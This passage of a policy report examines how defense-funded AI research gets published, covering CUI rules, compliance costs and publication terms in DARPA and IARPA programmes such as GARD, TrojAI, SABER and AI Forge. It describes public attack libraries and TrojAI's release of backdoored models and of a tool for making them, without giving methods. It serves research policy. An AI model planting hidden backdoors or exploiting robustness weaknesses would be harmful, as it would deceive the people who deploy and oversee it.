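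Code can then move into the secure system freely, but nothing should come out without review. Posting the paper and code from the first task before the second begins would be safest, since nobody could then suspect that restricted results had shaped them. If the team later finds a failure and invents a fix, the fix may reveal the failure. The team might be able to reproduce the problem on public images and publish that result, but it should ask the sponsor first, because it learned where to look from CUI.

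The final report to the Army can cover both tasks. Part 2002 encourages agencies to mark each portion separately, and a controlled paragraph does not make neighboring paragraphs controlled. Without portion markings, an administrator who sees "CUI" on every page may assume that the whole method is restricted.

If the project is split, the public paper can't show that the defense works on military photographs, which may be the result the sponsor cares about most, and outsiders can't check the controlled half. Foreign students may also be left out of the second task. CUI status alone does not exclude them, but Statement D limits who may receive the photographs, and export controls or an added agency restriction may also keep them out.

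### Cost and over-marking

Complaints about CUI are mostly about the cost of compliance and officials marking too much information. At a House hearing on 18 November 2026, the head of a five-person company testified that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses also described securing whole packages of data because a small part needed protection. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for the cost of compliance to small businesses.

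Universities can spread the expense over many projects. Purdue built a secure environment that more than 150 researchers and support staff now use, according to Purdue University's *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification* (2026). The investment makes sense for a university that does a lot of defense research. A small safety non-profit with one restricted data set would probably do better to decline the data or ask a partner with a secure system to run its code.

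The evidence on over-marking is weaker than the evidence on cost. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of them in favour of the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) lists inconsistent marking among the complaints. According to the company head at the November hearing, the department's own task force concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. These accounts make the problem credible, but they come largely from businesses that pay for compliance, and none measures how many documents officials mark wrongly. They also mostly concern manufacturing drawings, so they provide little evidence about AI papers.

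Officials have an incentive to over-mark because they may be blamed for releasing something harmful but probably won't be for delaying a harmless paper. Under Part 2002, wrongful marking counts as misuse of CUI, but the agency that applied the marking is responsible for most of the enforcement.

Supporters of strict security reply that the information is worth stealing. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard. The two positions are partly compatible. The same company head who complained about his quote told Congress that "the threat is real" and that the requirements should focus on the information that matters. EDUCAUSE asked the task force for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026).

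The pause may not help a university that works under a defense company, because the company can ask for more security than the Pentagon currently does. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused the requirements, and 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing them. Redspin carries out CMMC assessments, so it has a commercial interest in continued demand for them, and MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) does not report how many companies answered. A university that will handle only public models and public images should ask the company to confirm in the subcontract that it will send no CUI, and to drop the certification requirement for that work.

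## What defense AI programmes have let researchers publish

The best evidence of how sponsors apply award terms and security rules to papers comes from the AI programmes they have already funded. Three of these, on explanation, robustness and hidden backdoors, have finished, so outsiders can look at what the teams released.

### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid 11 teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes, to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. The teams' papers acknowledge funding through both procurement contracts and cooperative agreements, so the programme is a fair test of whether a contract prevents researchers from publishing results.

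DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme generally let its researchers publish. Two DARPA officials, David Gunning and David Aha, described all 12 teams and their methods in *AI Magazine* in 2019, while the work was still going on. The teams published at the usual machine-learning conferences throughout. When the programme ended, the journal *Applied AI Letters* devoted an issue to it, and the software company Kitware gathered code from the teams into a free toolkit called XAITK.

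Gunning and his colleagues reported in that issue that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of reading an explanation could hinder them. An agency that used its review powers to avoid embarrassment would have had a reason to cut those findings.

DARPA had few other reasons to withhold XAI research, though. The teams explained the decisions of image classifiers trained on public photographs, and of software agents in simulators and the video game *StarCraft II*. No researcher appears to have complained publicly that DARPA stopped an XAI paper, but an enemy could have learned very little from the programme about how a military system performs.

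### GARD and its public attack library

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019 and ran until about 2024, is a harder test because its teams studied how to make AI systems fail. In December 2021 DARPA publicised four free resources from the programme:

- Armory, a platform from the company Two Six Technologies for running repeatable tests of a defense;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's library of attacks and defenses;
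- APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs from the non-profit MITRE for testing object detectors against physical tampering;
- a self-study course from Google Research on how to test a defense properly.

The second item matters most for the argument over withholding. DARPA helped pay for a public library of working attack code, presumably because developers need realistic attacks to test their defenses. The defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke support the same reasoning. But IBM had released the library before GARD began, so DARPA was paying to extend something that attackers could already download. Its support is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a new attack that nobody else had.

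Armory and IBM's library both acknowledge DARPA contracts. Universities most often encountered the Pentagon's disclosure clause in contracts, so either DARPA approved these releases or somebody had determined that the work was free to publish. The acknowledgments don't show which. The difference matters to a team planning its own project, because if DARPA approved each release, it could also have refused.

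GARD's test data help explain why so much of the programme could be open. Armory's tests included finding objects in xView, a public set of satellite photographs that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped release in 2018. They also used simulated scenes from a drone's point of view. This let researchers work on something close to a military problem without handling restricted imagery. Our robustness team could do the same in the open half of its project.

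DARPA planned to hand GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024. If that office runs Armory, one of those tools, on a fielded system, the scores would be among the findings with the strongest case for secrecy. They would probably not be published, and their absence would be weak evidence of how DARPA treated the original researchers.

### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched TrojAI in 2019. Its teams looked for ways to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. IARPA paid them largely through procurement contracts.

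In its announcements in those years, IARPA usually said it anticipated no prepublication review of unclassified research. Performers had to send a courtesy copy at least five days before releasing a paper. IARPA also warned that it might require approval for releases that could disclose sensitive intelligence information. Five days is a trivial delay even in AI research, but the possible approval requirement is more troublesome because a right to refuse permission can count as a national security control under export law. A university could argue that the right has no effect until IARPA invokes it, but it would be safer to get that in writing.

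TrojAI's public output is large for an intelligence programme. NIST, which ran the tests, released collections of clean and backdoored trained models so that anyone could try to tell them apart. The first main training set alone contained 1,000 models, half of them backdoored. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published its software for making such models, a tool with obvious potential for misuse. IARPA's final report, published in 2026, covers problems the programme failed to solve as well as the detection methods that worked.

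Following ordinary good practice in testing, NIST withheld its test models while a round of the competition was open, because a team that had seen them could have tuned its detector to pass. It generally released them after the round closed.

XAI, GARD and TrojAI support the view that defense-funded safety research can be published, including attack code and work done under contracts. They are much weaker evidence about research on military systems, because all three relied heavily on public, simulated or purpose-built material, so their sponsors seldom had to choose between publishing results and protecting secrets.

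### Programmes still under way

In 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can and cannot do. Much of the work is theoretical. A theorem about a broad class of neural networks should easily qualify as fundamental research, on which DARPA does not expect to place publication restrictions under its standing terms. But using the same mathematics to calculate how often a particular military model fails could produce a restricted result. A team that wants to publish should therefore settle which models it will measure as well as which theorems it hopes to prove.

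A newer programme, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), goes further and requires the teams it funds to release their software as open source. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions by explicit logical steps that people can check. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reported its launch in February and described DARPA's hope for components that can be reused in both defense and commercial systems. Companies can only reuse components they can obtain, so DARPA has its own reason to want the code released.

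An approval clause would fit poorly with a duty to release code, but that duty is narrower than freedom to publish. It covers only software, so a team could meet it by posting a program while its sponsor was still considering the paper that explains the program's results. The duty also creates a problem for a university that builds on a company's proprietary code, because the university can't release code it doesn't own.

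Outside DARPA, a new Pentagon basic-research award follows a similar pattern. Rutgers leads the five-year, $7.5 million project with four other universities, working on AI that combines learning from data with logical rules. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, says the team will develop open-source software and try it on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response. A defense award can therefore begin with a public promise to release code, but this source is a university describing its plans in the project's first weeks, and only later papers and repositories can show whether the team keeps that promise.

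### SABER

DARPA took a different approach in 2025 with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). GARD's teams mostly tested defenses on public data, while SABER's are to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under attack. A successful project will therefore produce a list of weaknesses in systems the armed forces may use.

For this programme, DARPA offers only procurement contracts or other transactions, not grants or cooperative agreements. Bidders can ask for a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a programme that are classified and at what level, and the announcement allows for classified proposals. A university that bids should expect the disclosure clause or something like it. Even unclassified details of how a named system fails would probably be CUI.

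SABER is still consistent with NSDD-189's rule that classification be decided before an award, since bidders can learn from the guide, before signing, what they would be unable to publish. That is far better for a university than having a programme manager object to a finished paper. A university could also ask for a separate, publishable task on general test methods using public models.

No SABER assessment of a named system appears to be public. The programme is young and its subject is sensitive, so none would be public even if DARPA approved every request to publish papers on general methods.

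### AI Forge

AI Forge is closest to our two teams' work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme with the NSF and NIST's AI center on interpretability, robustness and AI control (techniques for keeping a system within its operators' intentions). In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's report *AI Forge*, which followed in June, lists 15 research challenges, including five in interpretability and five in robustness.

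The AI center was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November the front page of the programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey that order. DARPA's programme page uses the older name.

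Universities in AI Forge work through Riverside Research, a non-profit that runs the programme's forum of universities, companies and agencies, and do not sign agreements with DARPA. Riverside sends each solicitation to the member universities, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the online platform. A governing council chooses the projects, and Riverside then negotiates a 12-month subcontract with each winner. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million.

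This arrangement again raises the problem of inherited clauses. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals has said publicly what type of award Riverside holds, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon's disclosure clause applies to Riverside and whether Riverside has to pass it on. As a non-profit research organisation, Riverside has less reason than a weapons company to guard trade secrets, but it cannot waive a term that DARPA has imposed on it.

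### Signs that AI Forge will be open

DARPA has described the work as fundamental research from the beginning. Its *Request for Information* (2026), which asked universities in June what they could contribute, uses the phrase "fundamental AI research". Riverside's answers to applicants' questions require all proposed work to satisfy the programme's fundamental-research requirements. The visitor form for Pitch Day, when teams present their proposals, has applicants enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level.

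DARPA applied the label before the solicitation, as Carter's memorandum requires, and that timing helps a university that later has to argue about a paper. But a visitor form is not a contracting officer's written determination. If Riverside holds a procurement contract with the disclosure clause, each university needs such a determination to cover its task and should ask Riverside for a copy.

Riverside also expects teams to use permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse and redistribute code with few conditions. It encourages the Apache 2.0 licence and accepts an equivalent if the government approves it. In June DARPA told universities that were unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond.

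However, DARPA's request says the intellectual property is for sharing "among AI Forge forum participants", preferably under an open licence, so a team could give the forum its code under an Apache licence without ever posting it publicly. The licence would let any recipient pass the code on, unless another agreement forbade it. A team that wants to rely on the export rules for published software should post its code on a public site itself, and its subcontract should explicitly allow this.

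A software licence doesn't determine when the team may publish its paper. A subcontract could require both Apache 2.0 for the final code and 30 days' notice before the team sends out any manuscript. In a 12-month project, 30 days is a large share of the time available.

DARPA knew that publication terms could delay contracts. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government clauses within 30 days of selection. It asked those that had not which terms had slowed them down, giving intellectual property rights and "publication restrictions" as examples. The question doesn't mean that AI Forge imposes such restrictions. But universities have often taken more than a month to negotiate such clauses, so a contracts office under pressure to finish in 30 days may be tempted to accept one it would normally fight.

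The subcontract's publication clause is its most important term, but it does not appear in DARPA's or GovSignals' public material. Riverside sent its opportunity notice to forum members. The consolidated questions and answers cover budgets, page limits, licences and foreign participants at length, but not prepublication review. Perhaps the notice was clear enough on this that nobody needed to ask. Universities may also have left it for lawyers to settle after selection, when a team has the least room to negotiate.

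### People, data and security in AI Forge

The programme is stricter about people than about licences. Only American citizens and permanent residents may be principal investigators or co-principal investigators. In June DARPA had expected to apply this limit to all key research personnel, but the terms Riverside gave applicants were somewhat milder. People on H-1B work visas may serve as faculty researchers or technical leads.

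Every foreign participant must submit a justification form, a DARPA visitor form and two identification documents, and get approval before taking part in the pitch phase. Riverside also requires this paperwork from permanent residents, although export law treats them much like citizens. A doctoral student from abroad could therefore help write a proposal but miss the pitch while officials review her documents. These rules don't restrict what the team may publish, but limiting participation or refusing an individual student can put the fundamental-research exemption in dispute.

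The security terms are lighter than universities might have expected from the request for information, in which DARPA asked each of them whether it could support research involving CUI and whether it could support classified work. In later answers, Riverside asked for safeguards equivalent to CMMC Level 1, the level for work without CUI, and said a university could apply while still setting up a compliant system. Riverside also told applicants that data about human subjects are not CUI merely because access to them is restricted.

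These terms suggest that the first cycle was meant to run without CUI. DARPA may have asked about CUI and classified capacity to learn which universities could continue if a project moved towards military use. The programme has many potential users who might want such a move. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA. At the launch, an NSF official quoted by DARPA spoke of drawing on use cases from the intelligence community.

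Researchers could study most of the June challenges either openly or with sensitive material. The table applies the tests from earlier sections to four of them.

| Challenge | A version the team could probably publish | A version likely to need review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what causes a model's decisions | Tests of which internal features drive decisions in a public model | Predictions of how a model set up for a military mission behaves under stress |
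| Tracing failures that build up over many steps | A tracing method, tried on public AI agents | Logs of failures in a deployed system |
| Withstanding compromised training data | Limits on how much bad data can change a model, shown on public datasets | Tests on data that an agency collected |
| Measuring robustness credibly | The metrics, test code and scores of public models | Scores that officials use to certify a particular military system |

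The last row is the hardest because DARPA wants benchmarks whose results can support decisions to deploy real systems. A benchmark is more trustworthy when outsiders can examine it, but developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. TrojAI's approach would work here too. The team could publish the method and old test sets, and keep the current test set private until officials replace it.

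### The first awards and the second cycle

Nobody can yet judge AI Forge by its papers. In late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Riverside has since closed the first cycle, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but no list of winners appears to be public. A project that started this autumn would have until autumn 2027 to finish.

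*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in an agreement with the NSF. In it, the Pentagon's research chief promises to keep "ruthlessly securing taxpayer-funded research from foreign exploitation". Universities can probably expect close attention to foreign participants in later cycles, even if the publication terms stay the same.

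The second cycle has nine challenges across the three original areas and a new one, AI assurance. In the interpretability challenges, teams are to predict failures as they emerge and identify their causes. In robustness, they are to preserve a "mission" against adaptive adversaries and restore secure operation after a system has been compromised. These descriptions sound closer to operations than the first cycle's. A team could still work on the challenges with public models, but it should check whether the solicitation calls for tests on a sponsor's system.

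DARPA has not publicly said whether the publication terms, citizenship limits or security requirements will change. In late November the website still listed 23 October as the date for publishing the next schedule, though member universities may have seen more on their private portal.

The website's count of "published outcomes" might include work that only forum members can see, because GovSignals describes its platform as holding a published knowledge record in a secure workspace. The useful measure for a safety researcher is how many papers, datasets and programs people outside the forum can download.

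### Access to frontier models

The companies that supply the models may have more control over an AI Forge paper than the government does. DARPA promised university researchers access to frontier-scale computing power and models, and on its programme page it invites companies to work with them on "pre-competitive" problems, meaning those that firms can share before they compete over products. In the first cycle, researchers get access through the cloud. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals has published the terms that the model companies attach to that access.

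Those terms could be strict. NSDD-189 binds federal agencies and the First Amendment limits governments, so neither restricts a company lending its own model. The company can therefore ask for a veto over publication, which DARPA says it does not expect to impose on fundamental research, and the university can only negotiate or go without the model.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, said in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR noted that this was not true of its other published reports. No government contract was involved, but under a defense award, this would be called approval before release, the most restrictive kind of review.

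The result was still a long public report, and OpenAI had a reasonable case for some control because it had shared information about an unreleased product that competitors would have liked to see. It might have shared much less without the agreement. But a general approval right also covers findings that are merely bad for business. Readers can't tell whether the company asked for changes, so METR was right to disclose the arrangement.

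Carlini and colleagues also left some details of an OpenAI model out of their paper on extracting part of a commercial model. A narrow omission that researchers openly describe does far less damage than a veto over the whole paper.

Ordinary commercial terms can be a problem even without a special agreement. AI companies commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer their models or use the output to build competing ones. An interpretability researcher tries to work out how a model operates, which a cautious lawyer could call reverse engineering. The forum would help universities a great deal by obtaining one written permission for such research from each company, so that 129 institutions did not have to ask separately.

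The more a company reveals to researchers, the more confidentiality it will probably ask for. A robustness team that only sends questions to a chatbot and records the answers sees roughly what a paying customer sees, so the company has little to protect beyond the flaws the team finds. An interpretability team needs the model's internal activity or its weights, which are among the company's most valuable property. Interpretability research could therefore come with the tightest confidentiality terms, even though it is generally the safest to publish.

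Cloud access may reduce the difficulty in the first cycle because it restricts what the team can study. If a company only lets the team send questions to the model and read its answers, the team has little confidential material to leak, but it can't study the model's internal features. It could study those features in a model with public weights, then query the closed model to check whether it behaves the same way. The paper would make a weaker claim about the closed model, but the team could publish nearly all of it.

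A company's veto can also disqualify the team from the fundamental-research exemption, as in the earlier example of the closed chatbot. Confidentiality terms can conflict with AI Forge's licensing rule, since a team can't release code under Apache 2.0 if it contains a company's confidential details. Riverside requires applicants to disclose any existing intellectual property that does not have a permissive licence. A team should also disclose model-access terms, and show them to its university's export office before signing.

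On present evidence, when a project is fundamental research and uses a closed model, the frontier company's confidentiality terms will probably restrict a paper more than DARPA does. Under a SABER contract, the government's terms would be stricter. A team that works only with public models avoids almost all of the companies' terms, apart from those in the model's licence.

### Papers that never appeared

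All of this evidence is biased in favour of openness, because suppressed papers are much harder to find than published ones. If DARPA had approved 95 GARD papers, a search would turn up the same 95 whether it had refused five others or none. Researchers who know whether any were refused may have agreed not to discuss it, or may stay quiet because they want another award.

Like refusals, self-censorship leaves no record, and a posted preprint doesn't show how long the researchers waited for permission. Universities that turned down an award over its publication clause are also missing from the programme's output, so the remaining teams are disproportionately those that either won good terms or didn't mind bad ones.

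Counting papers can also overstate a defense programme's contribution, because other sponsors may have provided much of the support for a paper or tool that credits it.

Some withheld research is still on record, because the Pentagon's technical information centre collects reports with limited distribution statements, and people with access can see what exists. Congress or an inspector general could compare each programme's planned deliverables with its public ones. The simplest improvement would be for DARPA's Public Release Center to publish yearly figures on how many requests it received, approved, changed and refused, and how long its reviews took, which it could do without identifying any papers.

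AI Forge could supply better evidence than the older programmes because its projects are short and Riverside chooses them in separate cycles. If DARPA names the winners and describes what each promised to produce, outsiders can check a year later which papers and software have appeared, and ask the teams about the rest.
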